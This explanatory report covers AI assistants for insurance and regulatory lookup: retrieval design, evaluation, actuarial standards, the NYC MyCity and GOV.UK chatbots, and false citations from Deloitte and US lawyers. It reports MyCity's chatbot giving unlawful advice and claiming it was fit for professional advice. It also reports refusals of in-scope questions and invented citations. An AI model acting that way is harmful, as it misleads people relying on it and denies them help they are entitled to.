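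The new version ranks articles with BM25, the word-matching method from the Luxembourg test, but weights the parts of each file differently. A match in an article's keywords counts ten times as much as a match in its text, a match in its summary eight times as much, and a match in its title five times as much. An article with "portfolio transfer" among its keywords can therefore outrank one that repeats the phrase only in its text.

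Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote the keywords and summaries in this index, and Claude Opus checked and refined them. The developer describes no human check of the results. A wrong keyword could push the right article down the ranking, and the user would see no sign of it.

The developer extracted 2,882 references between articles and stored them in a cross-reference graph, which links articles to the ones they cite. When the search finds an article, the software adds the most relevant articles cited in it. A question that leads to Article 121 should then also bring up the reserve provisions in Title 5, even if they share few words with the question.

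The graph only helps if the search finds a good starting article, and the results also depend on how many steps of references the software follows from there. The developer describes a solvency article that refers to three provisions on an insurer's own funds, which in turn refer to valuation criteria in another title. Software that followed references for only one step would retrieve the three provisions but miss the criteria. But if each article referred to three others, following references for three steps would add up to 39 articles (3 + 9 + 27) to the prompt, most of them probably irrelevant. A graph of explicit references also can't find an applicable rule that no article refers to.

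The developer claims that the design eliminates citation hallucinations but gives no error rate, only examples of searches that used to fail and now find the right provisions. The developer also concedes that when the search fails, the model gives irrelevant answers with real citations, which the developer considers better than inventing citations. Magesh and colleagues took nearly the opposite view of legal tools, because a real but misleading citation is harder to spot than an invented one.

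Two of the developer's other decisions would help a reviewer more directly. The tool has a reading mode that uses no language model and shows each reference in a provision as a link, so a reviewer can open the cited text and follow its references. The developer also intends the tool only for people who already know the regulations. Someone who knows that a rule on portfolio transfers exists, but has forgotten where, can probably recognise a wrong result that a newcomer would miss.

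### Buying, prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

A firm that does not want to build a search system can buy a pre-built tool, paste the relevant text into the prompt of a general assistant, or fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on the firm's own examples. The table compares these options with retrieval.

| Option | What it changes | Main costs | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
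| Pre-built tool | The vendor supplies the model, search method and settings | Subscription, testing | Errors of every kind, which the buyer often cannot trace |
| Prompting with pasted text | The text and instructions that the model receives | Staff time, and a charge for all the pasted text | Misreading, overlooked details, rules that nobody pasted in |
| Retrieval | Software selects the text that the model receives | Preparing, indexing and updating documents | Missed exceptions, misreading, real but inapplicable citations |
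| Fine-tuning | The model itself | Example answers, training, retraining when rules change | Invented or outdated rules, with no passage to check |

Pasting text is the simplest option, and its main limit is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Balona (2025), in *Operationalizing LLMs*, a guide that the Society of Actuaries commissioned, estimates how many pages fit:

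pages = α × context window × 0.75 ÷ 500

The window is measured in tokens. A token is about three quarters of a word, and a page holds about 500 words. The factor α, typically 0.5, leaves room for the question and allows for weaker performance near the limit. At that value, a window of 128,000 tokens, common when Balona wrote, has room for about 96 pages. *After the headlines* (Odozi, 2025) reports that leading models advertised windows of about a million tokens by the end of 2025, and puts the usable part at perhaps a third to a half. Using those fractions as α in Balona's formula gives about 500 to 750 pages.

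Many rating manuals would now fit in a model's prompt. In the paint warehouse example, pasting in the whole manual removes the risk that the search misses page 213. The model may still overlook the exclusion among hundreds of pages, and the firm pays to process all of them for every question. A team with one moderately long manual should probably test this option before building a search system, but it would not work for a large archive of filings.

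Retrieval handles larger collections, and a firm can replace a superseded document without retraining the model. But Yin and colleagues at the consultancy Milliman point out that databases often speed up the search by comparing the question with only some of the passages, which can miss the best match. They think this is usually not a major problem, because the aim is a reasonable answer, though they advise closer scrutiny where accuracy matters most. Regulatory questions need that scrutiny, because a search that finds the general rule but misses the exception can produce a plausible but wrong answer.

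The computing bill for fine-tuning can be small. In Balona's example, the model processes a million tokens of training text, about 1,500 pages, ten times at $25 per million tokens, for a total of $250. The larger expense is the staff time needed to write and check the examples, test the result and repeat the work when a rule changes. Balona advises firms to try the other methods first. Fine-tuning suits a stable task such as writing in a fixed format better than it suits looking up current rules, because the model still answers from memory.

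The Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *AI in Actuarial Science* also recommends starting with retrieval. Three members of the consultancy EY Canada wrote it, and it does not represent the institute's position. The paper illustrates prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning by asking why an insurer's reserves rose from $100 million to $110 million in a quarter. Without any of these methods, the model replies in generalities. In the prompting example, the user supplies the discount rates, a duration of ten years (a measure of how strongly a liability's value responds to interest rates) and a $4 million effect from new mortality assumptions. The discount rate fell by 0.4 percentage points, so the model estimates its effect at $100 million × 10 × 0.004 = $4 million. Together, the two effects leave $2 million of the increase unexplained. In the retrieval example, software finds a breakdown with the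 same three amounts. The fine-tuned model names likely causes without amounts.

These are illustrations without test data, and they partly compare how much information each model received. In the prompting example, the model attributes the remaining $2 million to factors "such as experience variances", although nothing in the prompt supports that. A reviewer should look for small errors of this kind, but the consultants do not mention it. Insurance Portal's *Senior actuaries call for best practices for generative artificial intelligence usage* noted that an earlier paper by two of the three did not discuss how companies deal with hallucinations.

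Yin and colleagues compared several products in late 2024 for firms deciding whether to buy or build an assistant. Microsoft's Copilot Studio required no programming but gave users no control over how the search worked, while a custom-built system gave complete control but required programmers. The products and their limits have probably changed since, but buyers can still ask for the same features, especially a view of the retrieved passages. Balona also suggests asking whether the provider will keep a model version fixed for at least six months, since an update can change the answers to questions the firm has already tested.

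A firm can build an assistant without hosting the model. In *LLMs hold promise for the actuarial field*, Hall (2025), who directs research at the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, considers renting a model through a programming interface simpler, faster and cheaper than running one independently. The firm could then control its documents and search while an outside company supplies the model.

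### The E-Forum case study

A firm needs a way to score the answers before it relies on any of these designs. *Bridging Data Divides* (Filimonov, 2025), a case study in the Casualty Actuarial Society's E-Forum, demonstrates several scoring methods on one environmental report about one property. An insurer can use such reports to judge a property's pollution risk. The assistant has to retrieve passages from the report and identify contaminants such as lead, asbestos or PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals.

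Filimonov describes human reviewers who compare the assistant's answers with an expert's and build a set of trusted test cases. Because this is slow, he proposes that a second language model do some of the scoring. This model can check whether an answer agrees with the expert's, rate it from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two answers. He considers choosing between answers more reliable than rating them, and recommends defining in advance what each rating means.

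The case study has no measured results. Filimonov shows one answer that fails because it lacks a key detail and another that scores 4 out of 5, but he does not report how many answers were scored, how accurate they were, or how often the human and model scores agreed. His statement that models judge text much as people do relies on a general 2023 study that did not test environmental reports. The paper is useful as a description of a method, but it provides no evidence that the method works for insurance documents.

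For rule lookups where a missing exception reverses the result, a yes-or-no comparison with an expert's answer is a safer measure than a five-point scale. A judge using the scale might give "10% (page 212)" a 4, since the discount and the page are real and the answer omits only the exclusion. The yes-or-no comparison would fail it because the expert's answer is "no discount".

### What actuaries must do before relying on an answer

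Professional standards hold actuaries responsible for their work whatever tool they use, much as courts hold lawyers responsible for their briefs. In the United States, the main standard on models is the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (ASOP 56). It covers actuaries who build, select or use models, including models developed by others when the actuary is responsible for the output. Buying a tool therefore does not transfer the duty to the vendor.

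*Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI*, a discussion paper from the American Academy of Actuaries (Contingencies), treats generative AI as a model covered by ASOP 56. The paper is not binding, but the standards it discusses are, and it explains how three of them apply to AI output.

ASOP 56 requires the actuary to choose a model that reasonably suits its purpose and to validate its output. It also has sections on testing models and on review by another professional. Milliman's *Coordinating VM-31 with ASOP No. 56 Modeling* adds that an actuary who communicates results should understand the model's basic operations, its important weaknesses and the limits of its data. Few actuaries can examine the inside of a commercial language model. For a model that others developed, ASOP 56 calls for "a reasonable attempt to have a basic understanding" and practical efforts to comply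 with the rest of the standard.

ASOP 23, the standard on data quality, requires actuaries to consider whether data are appropriate and sufficient, look for questionable values, and disclose unresolved concerns. It defines data as numerical, census or classification information and excludes general or qualitative information. That definition covers a table of mortality rates that an assistant extracts from a filing, but not the paragraph on when to use the table. The validation duty in ASOP 56 matters here because an actuary who checked only the figures would miss the more important question of when to use them.

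ASOP 41, the standard on communications, requires an actuary to state how far the work relies on other sources. The Academy's paper suggests disclosing whether AI searched for information, summarised documents, produced figures or evaluated results. A report on the paint warehouse's premium might state that an assistant found the discount rule and that the actuary read the whole section of the manual. A later reviewer would learn much more from this than from a general notice that the firm uses AI.

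The paper does not address minor uses in which AI serves only as a search engine or writing aid. An actuary who uses an assistant to find page 212 and then works from the manual is close to this, but one who copies the 10% into a premium calculation is relying on the model's output. The paper bluntly rejects the excuse "Well, that's what the model told me!" It also warns that an actuary who isn't qualified to do a task without AI probably isn't qualified to do it with AI.

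Balona's guide for the Society of Actuaries gives more operational advice, although the opinions are his own, not the society's policy. It recommends that people routinely review and challenge the output, and that a named person or committee be accountable for it. Before using a model for a task, the firm should consider how often the model might fail and how severe the consequences would be. Misread compliance requirements may be as common as spelling mistakes in summaries, but they are serious enough to justify reading every source.

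In the United Kingdom, Principle 2 of the Actuaries' Code requires members of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries to work competently and with care. Odozi, who wrote with the institute's working party on AI ethics, concludes that whoever signs off a piece of work must ensure that any AI-generated content in it is accurate. The institute's guide to data science and AI also calls for care about whether output from third-party tools is true.

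British and American advice differs on using one model to check another. Odozi recommends having a second model criticise the first one's output, and says that the same model can do both jobs. The Academy's paper cautions that an AI tool checking another AI tool may have the same blind spots. The self-checking trials behind *ActuBench* support this caution. In the warehouse example, even a different model would miss the exclusion if it received only page 212.

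The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state regulators, published a model bulletin in 2023 that calls on insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems. Filimonov reports that nearly half the states had adopted or adapted the bulletin's main provisions by December 2024. He recommends keeping the citations, model changes and test results as an audit trail. These records help an insurer trace an error after someone has noticed it.

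### Evidence on actuarial review

None of this guidance specifies how much checking is enough. The Academy's paper lets actuaries use professional judgement to decide whether to evaluate a system fully or only confirm its key results. Evidence on how well review works would help them decide, but no known published trial measures how many of an assistant's errors actuaries catch.

The nearest study concerns insurance claims. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) had a language model read synthetic claim files and extract 14 variables, such as injury severity and lawsuit risk. The Casualty Actuarial Society funded the work. Two pharmacists with access to the documents scored the output for 20 claims on ten quality measures, from 1 to 5. Their average scores were 4.01 and 4.22.

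The two reviewers' scores differed by at least two points on 38 of the 200 items, and these disagreements affected 17 of the 20 claims. Their weighted kappa was 0.53, which indicates moderate agreement. A third reviewer settled the large disagreements, about 60% of which Lieberthal and colleagues attribute to borderline cases, such as whether an injury was moderate or major. A firm with only one reviewer would not have discovered these disagreements.

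These scores do not measure how many errors the reviewers missed. To find out, researchers would have to insert known errors into the output and count how many the reviewers caught. The files may also have been unusually easy, because language models had written much of the text. Lieberthal and colleagues acknowledge that real records contain scanning errors, odd abbreviations and gaps that synthetic ones may lack.

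The study also tested a way to reduce review by having the model give each value a confidence score between 0 and 1. Experts agreed with more than 95% of the values that scored above 0.85 and about 85% of those between 0.70 and 0.85. Lower scores marked values for manual review. Lieberthal and colleagues suggest that firms could process high-confidence cases without human intervention. But each claim has 14 variables, so if experts agreed with exactly 95% of the values and the disagreements were independent, about half of all claims (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%) would contain at least one value that an expert would dispute.

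## Government chatbots that advised businesses and the public directly

Lieberthal and colleagues suggested that firms could skip human review of an assistant's most confident output. Some governments have gone further, with chatbots whose answers nobody checks before users read them. Those users may be shop owners or parents with no legal training. New York City and the British government each developed such a chatbot in 2023. The city opened its chatbot to everyone within months and shut it down in early 2026. The British chatbot went through more than two years of trials before its official launch in May 2026.

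### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City Mayor Eric Adams announced a chatbot for people who ran or wanted to start a business. The NYC Mayor's Office promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023). According to the office's *Transcript* (2023) of the launch, owners could ask questions instead of reading page after page, and the service would help them comply with city codes.

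New York City's chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and used material from the city's Department of Small Business Services. The investigative newsroom The Markup tested it five months after its announcement and found that it made serious errors on basic questions (*NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*, 2024).

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law at the time |
|---|---|---|
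| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some homes that the owner or the owner's family lives in |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, although tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, unless it has a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card |

The vouchers in the first row include Section 8, a federal programme that helps people on low incomes pay rent. *Best Practices for Housing Providers to Avoid Source of Income Discrimination* (NYC Commission on Human Rights, 2023) lists only two exceptions to the duty to accept them. One is for an unadvertised unit in a building with no more than two families, where the owner or a relative lives. The other is for a room in the owner's or a relative's home. Neither applies if the unit receives public assistance. The rule on tips comes from state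 law, which forbids employers to take "any part of the gratuities" (*§ 196-d. Gratuities*, Justia, 2024).

The chatbot answered that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash. The city council had passed such a requirement in 2020, and it appears in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments*. That page and the voucher guidance come from agencies other than the one whose material the chatbot used, so it may have made both errors because its collection lacked the right pages. If so, the chatbot should have answered that it had found nothing on the subject.

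Rosalind Black, housing director at Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot and found more false answers. It told her that landlords could lock out a tenant and charge any rent they liked. New York forbids locking out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and it limits the rent of many apartments. The Markup got similar errors in other languages, but could not establish whether anyone had acted on the false answers.

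The voucher rule has since become harder to state. In March 2026, a state appeals court struck down New York State's ban on rejecting tenants for their source of income. The court held that accepting Section 8 forces landlords to permit inspections and open their records, which violates the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, according to Phillips Nizer's *New York Appellate Court Invalidates Section 8 Source of Income Requirement* (2026). The state appealed, and The Legal Aid Society (2026) filed a brief in the case in August. The city has a separate law, but a landlord could try the same argument against it. An assistant answering the question today would have to explain this uncertainty rather than just say "yes".

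### Different answers to the same question

The chatbot once told a Markup reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept vouchers. When ten of the reporter's colleagues asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not have to. Quartz also asked it a version of the question and got the correct answer. Answers often vary like this because language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

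This makes a single spot check unreliable. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on one attempt in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing no error. With ten independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one error is 65%, and it takes 29 attempts to reach 95%. A city whose staff try each question once before launch could miss errors that many users will later see.

The chatbot's answers were still inconsistent in 2025. When city auditors asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It gave a useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" only when the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the results. The New York City Comptroller's 2025 audit report on the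 Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity system warns that these inconsistencies could particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

### Warnings, an audit and a shutdown

Adams kept the chatbot online. "It's wrong in some areas, and we've got to fix it," he said (Allen, 2024, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*). His chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that also improved with time. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

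City officials were right that developers can't predict everything people will ask, but they could have found out more from invited volunteers who knew they were testing a prototype. The city's page instead described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", with a small note that it might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content.

After the investigation, the city strengthened the note on the chatbot's web page. It now described the chatbot as a beta product and told users to double-check its information and not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city had apparently not changed how the model answered questions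 about its own limits.

The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025, it added material from 311, the city's general information service. But the chatbot then turned away questions it should have answered. In a city review of 48 such questions, it failed to answer 23, including five about childcare.

New York City's technology office told the City Comptroller's auditors that the chatbot was over 95% accurate and had almost no hallucinations. The auditors found that the office had based its rate on the number of prompts recorded, not questions asked. Measured against all questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "Room for Improvement". Its reports for that month recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors had produced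 some easily.

The auditors and the office also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors put negative feedback at 71% of rated answers, while the office put it at about 2% of all responses. Neither figure measures accuracy. Most users left no rating, and dissatisfied people may be more likely to leave one. A rating also depends on what the user knows, so a landlord who wanted to turn away a voucher holder might have rated the false answer positively.

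By the end of 2025, the city had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by February 4. A city law requires a new office to assess the algorithms that agencies use and handle complaints about them. The office was due by June, but there was no sign of it in July, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

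### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, GOV.UK, built the first prototype of its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in July 2023 and tested the chatbot with hundreds of invited users late that year. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But GDS held the chatbot back because its answers were not accurate enough for a government site, according to GDS's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). This was sensible, since people who don't know the tax rules can't easily judge whether an answer is true, even if they can judge whether it is clear.

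The Government Digital Service (GDS) chose retrieval-augmented generation over fine-tuning for its chatbot because GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages and departments update them often, according to its paper *GOV.UK Chat*. GDS then ran two public pilots. In the first, on the web, it recruited 10,136 people, who asked 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK phone app over four weeks.

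The Government Digital Service (GDS) used subject experts and automated tools to assess GOV.UK Chat's answers. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot and reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot. They used these samples to measure quality, and no expert checked an answer before the user saw it. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%.

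An answer from GOV.UK Chat counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. This is stricter in one respect than the Stanford test, where a true but partial answer could count as correct. Some of GOV.UK Chat's inaccurate answers may therefore contain nothing false, but GDS did not say what share contained false statements. GDS also claimed that GOV.UK Chat scored higher than popular consumer assistants on government questions, but gave no figures for those products.

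The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, then out of 100 such questions, the chatbot answers about 79 accurately and nine inaccurately, and leaves 12 unanswered.

In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures are almost the same as in 2023, when GDS judged the answers too inaccurate for release. Satisfaction might not depend much on accuracy, but GDS analysed only 45 survey responses from the app, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, which is large enough to hide a real improvement.

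People also made 508 attempts during the pilots to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. This is encouraging, but it does not show how the chatbot handles sincere questions, the kind that led to problems in New York.

Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users wanted them faster. GDS is considering showing the first part of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. That would require redesigning some safeguards, presumably because they check the whole answer before anyone sees it. Because no human reviews the answers, the automatic checks are the last chance to stop a bad one, and showing text sooner could let more bad answers through.

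GDS officially launched the chatbot in the app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Users have to sign in and opt in, and telephone helplines remain available (UK government, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). If one in ten of them asked a single question within the chatbot's scope, about 5,000 people would receive an inaccurate answer at the rates above. In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) still described it as "an experimental AI tool". GDS planned to start testing ways to offer it across the GOV.UK website later in the year.

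### How the two chatbots differed

| | MyCity chatbot | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | More than 2,000 business pages, plus 311 material from March 2025 | Guidance on GOV.UK, a site with more than 700,000 pages |
| Testing before general release | A 2023 test, known from a one-page summary | A trial in 2023 and two pilots with more than 10,000 people |
| Refusals | A standard apology, which also appeared for questions within scope | No answers beyond government guidance; clarifying questions when a query is ambiguous |
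| Warnings | A small note at first, later a stronger one that users had to accept | A message to double-check answers, with links to the source pages |

Testing is probably the most important difference. The New York auditors could not tell from the one-page summary whether the city had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers before launch. GDS measured accuracy before release and delayed the launch when the result was too low. The city also called its chatbot a pilot, but any business owner could use it and might reasonably have taken its answers as official.

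Document coverage is harder to compare. A larger collection contains more of the rules but also more irrelevant pages that the search could return. New York's collection was small for the questions users were invited to ask. For example, someone opening a restaurant needs to know the rules on tips, cash and trash, which come from several agencies and the state.

Refusal rules can be too loose or too strict. MyCity's chatbot gave confident but wrong answers on some subjects, and later refused questions about city services that it should have answered. In the web pilot, GOV.UK Chat sometimes gave no answer because of how users had phrased their questions, so GDS had it ask for clarification. Asking for clarification should also help people who leave out a decisive fact, as the law students and other undergraduates in the *LexPilot* experiment often did.

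None of this proves that better testing made GOV.UK Chat more accurate than New York's chatbot. Nobody has put comparable questions to both, and the accuracy figures come from the organisations that ran the chatbots or, for New York, from auditors who reanalysed the city's data. GOV.UK Chat also uses newer models (Anthropic's Claude), and GDS attributes part of its improvement to advances in the models. But because of the delay, the British public never had general access to the less accurate early versions.

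### Whether a warning can replace review

Both governments told users to check the answers, which is reasonable when one page settles the question and the user can understand it. For example, a parent who asks GOV.UK Chat how to apply for free childcare can open the linked page and compare it with the answer.

Many users of the New York chatbot could not check its answers so easily. It often gave no links, although its page told people to use them. A false answer that no rule exists is especially hard to check, because there is no page to open. A business owner would have to search several agencies' websites for a rule that the city's own chatbot had said did not exist. A lawyer reviewing the same answer might remember the cash law or suspect that one existed, but the city had offered the chatbot to people who lacked that knowledge.

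Links will also help less as answers become more complex. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes a plan to combine guidance from the tax, benefits and education departments in a single answer. This could save a family a lot of searching, but no single page would confirm the whole answer. The combined answer could be wrong even if each page was right, for example if claiming one benefit affected eligibility for another.

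A standing warning also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. It applies to every answer, so if the chatbot is 90% accurate, a user who obeyed the warning would check about ten answers for every wrong one. Many people would probably stop checking after several correct answers.

Users who check every answer lose much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save. Andrew Rigie, who heads an association of New York restaurants and bars, said in TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law* that the chatbot "needs to work" and objected to having to go back to his lawyers after asking it a question.

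GDS found that users expected warnings and appreciated features that made checking easy. This is a reason to keep the warnings and features, but it does not show that people used them.

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that an operator may be liable for its chatbot's wrong answer even when that answer links to the correct rule. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that he could have found the correct rule on that page.

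A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Kevin Kim, New York's commissioner for small businesses, alluded to the incident at a panel in March 2024, saying "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup.

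The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a company selling a service, so it does not establish that a city would have to compensate someone its chatbot misled. A prominent warning might also have changed the outcome.

Even an effective warning would protect only the people who saw it. If a New York landlord had turned away a tenant with a voucher because of the chatbot's answer, the tenant would have lost the apartment without ever seeing the disclaimer that the landlord could have read. Under the city's guidance for landlords, a willful violation can cost up to $250,000. The landlord might argue that a mistake based on official information was not willful, but the tenant could still seek damages, which have no upper limit.

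## Professional work that went out with false citations

Nobody reviewed the New York chatbot's answers before landlords and shop owners read them. Clients who hire a consultancy or a law firm pay for that kind of review. In the four cases below, from Australia and the United States, professionals delivered work with invented sources or false quotations, and someone outside the firm found the errors each time. Judges asked the American lawyers how they had prepared their filings, so the court records show what each person checked and left to others.

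### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consultancy Deloitte on the Targeted Compliance Framework, which governs automated penalties in the welfare system. The department had commissioned the report as an assurance review, an independent assessment of whether a system works as it should. The work took seven months and cost A$440,000 (about US$290,000).

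Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the sources cited in Deloitte's Australian welfare review did not exist. The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August, according to Fortune (2025). The false material included academic papers, reports attributed to experts in law and software engineering, and a quotation from a federal court judge. Particle.news' *Deloitte to Partially Refund Fee After AI Errors in Australian Welfare Review* adds that the report attributed the quotation to Justice Jennifer Davies and misspelled her name.

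Deloitte's corrected version, dated 26 September, removed the quotation and, by NextWave AI's count, more than a dozen false references. It also disclosed, as the July version had not, that the team had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own Microsoft cloud account, according to Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. AINews reported that the exact amount would become public only after the payment.

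Less is known about Deloitte's internal review than about the lawyers' reviews in the other three cases. Deloitte did not detect the false references before delivering the report (Briefly's *Deloitte's AI governance failure exposes critical gap in enterprise quality controls*), and neither did the department before publishing it. Looking up a title or searching a published judgment for a quotation takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of welfare law, but apparently nobody did this for every reference. Deloitte has not explicitly confirmed that the model produced the false ones (The National CIO Review's *Deloitte Accelerates Claude Expansion Amid Government Refund Controversy*), but the check would have been the same if a person had invented them.

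Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the report's "substantive content, findings and recommendations", and the department agreed. Rudge argued that the false references showed that claims in the original report had no real evidence behind them. Other evidence could still support the findings, so Deloitte may be right about its conclusions, but readers of the July version could not use the false references to check the claims they were cited for. In November, Fortune (2025) covered similar allegations about a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

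### Three rounds of software in *Flycatcher*

Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer who practises alone, represented Affable Avenue, one of several businesses that the toy company Flycatcher had sued for trademark infringement. In June 2025, he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 did not exist, and several real ones did not contain the words he quoted from them.

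Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026) that Feldman told the court he had found cases through Google searches and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, checked the citations with a second product, Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". When Failla suggested that he had not fully checked the citations himself, he replied, "Correct, I did not." He said he had not had time to visit a bar association library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis without a subscription.

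Feldman suggested that the checking software had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla found this account incoherent and concluded that he had used AI to generate the cases and never verified them. His testimony is therefore poor evidence of how well vLex or Paxton AI detects invented cases. Failla added that he would have broken the rules even if his account were true, because he had submitted cases without reading them.

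A small human check would probably have been enough to stop the brief. Of its 60 cases, 14 were invented, so someone who looked up ten at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one invented case.

Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, who also wanted the court to dismiss the claims, did look up the citations. Two days after the filing, he emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight that did not contain the quotations attributed to them. Feldman asked him to check the next draft as well. MacMull refused and informed the judge.

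Feldman then made two more citation errors. His written explanation to the court attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York ruling on invented citations, but the quotation came from an article about the ruling. In August, he submitted a reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.", a case that does not exist. To prove that it did, he sent the judge a screenshot of a Google Scholar search showing a real case with a very similar name. That case had a different citation and concerned credit reports, while the brief was about New York's law on deceptive trade practices. He had meant to cite another *Himmelstein* decision, which he had cited in an earlier letter to the court.

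The screenshot shows how a reviewer can "confirm" an invented case by stopping at the first similar name. Another shortcut Feldman used for unpublished cases was to look for a second case that cited the first. Failla accepted that this is a normal part of research, but it shows only what another court thought the cited case had decided, so the lawyer still has to read that case.

On 5 February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defense. She left damages to be decided later. She found that Feldman had acted in bad faith, because he knew or avoided learning that his citations were false and continued after several warnings. She did not object to his using AI. Affable had not written the brief, but it bore the harshest consequence because US courts generally treat clients as bound by what their lawyers do.

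In October, Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull's side $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). MacMull's side had requested $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman had limited means. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, these figures imply about 73 hours of work, including the time spent on the fee request. At five minutes per lookup, Feldman could have spent five hours checking whether all 60 cases existed, although reading them would have taken longer.

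### Four partners and an invented precedent

Feldman worked alone, but Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 lawyers, had several partners available to review a brief that still went out citing an invented case.

In January 2025, a Chicago jury awarded more than $24 million in a case over two children who had suffered brain damage from lead paint in public housing. The law firm representing the landlord, the Chicago Housing Authority, challenged the verdict in March. The trial judge had barred the authority from suggesting other sources of lead unless an expert connected them to the children. In its motion, the firm argued that this was a mistake and cited *Mack v. Anderson*, in which "the Supreme Court" had supposedly allowed such evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers could not find the case and told the court in May that it seemed to be made up.

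Judge Thomas Cushing (2025) writes in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* that Danielle Malaty, a partner at the firm, drafted parts of the motion with ChatGPT and did not look up the cases. She knew that the model could hallucinate, but said she had not understood that it could make up whole citations. She expected other partners to review her work before anyone filed it.

Larry Mason, the lead lawyer, had asked a partner from the firm's appeals group to run the drafting team. He told the court that he "went through the brief just to verify typos, accuracy of fact." He did not think he was supposed to check more than 58 cases. According to the firm, the team sent finished documents to Mason's assistant, who filed them using a template that already contained Mason's electronic signature.

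Review failed because Malaty left the citations to the partners above her, and Mason left them to the team below him. More reviewers would not have helped unless one of them had the job of opening the cited cases. Under Illinois law, a signature certifies that the signer has read the document and made a reasonable inquiry, so signing could have been a final prompt to ask who had opened the cases. A template that adds the signature automatically removes that prompt.

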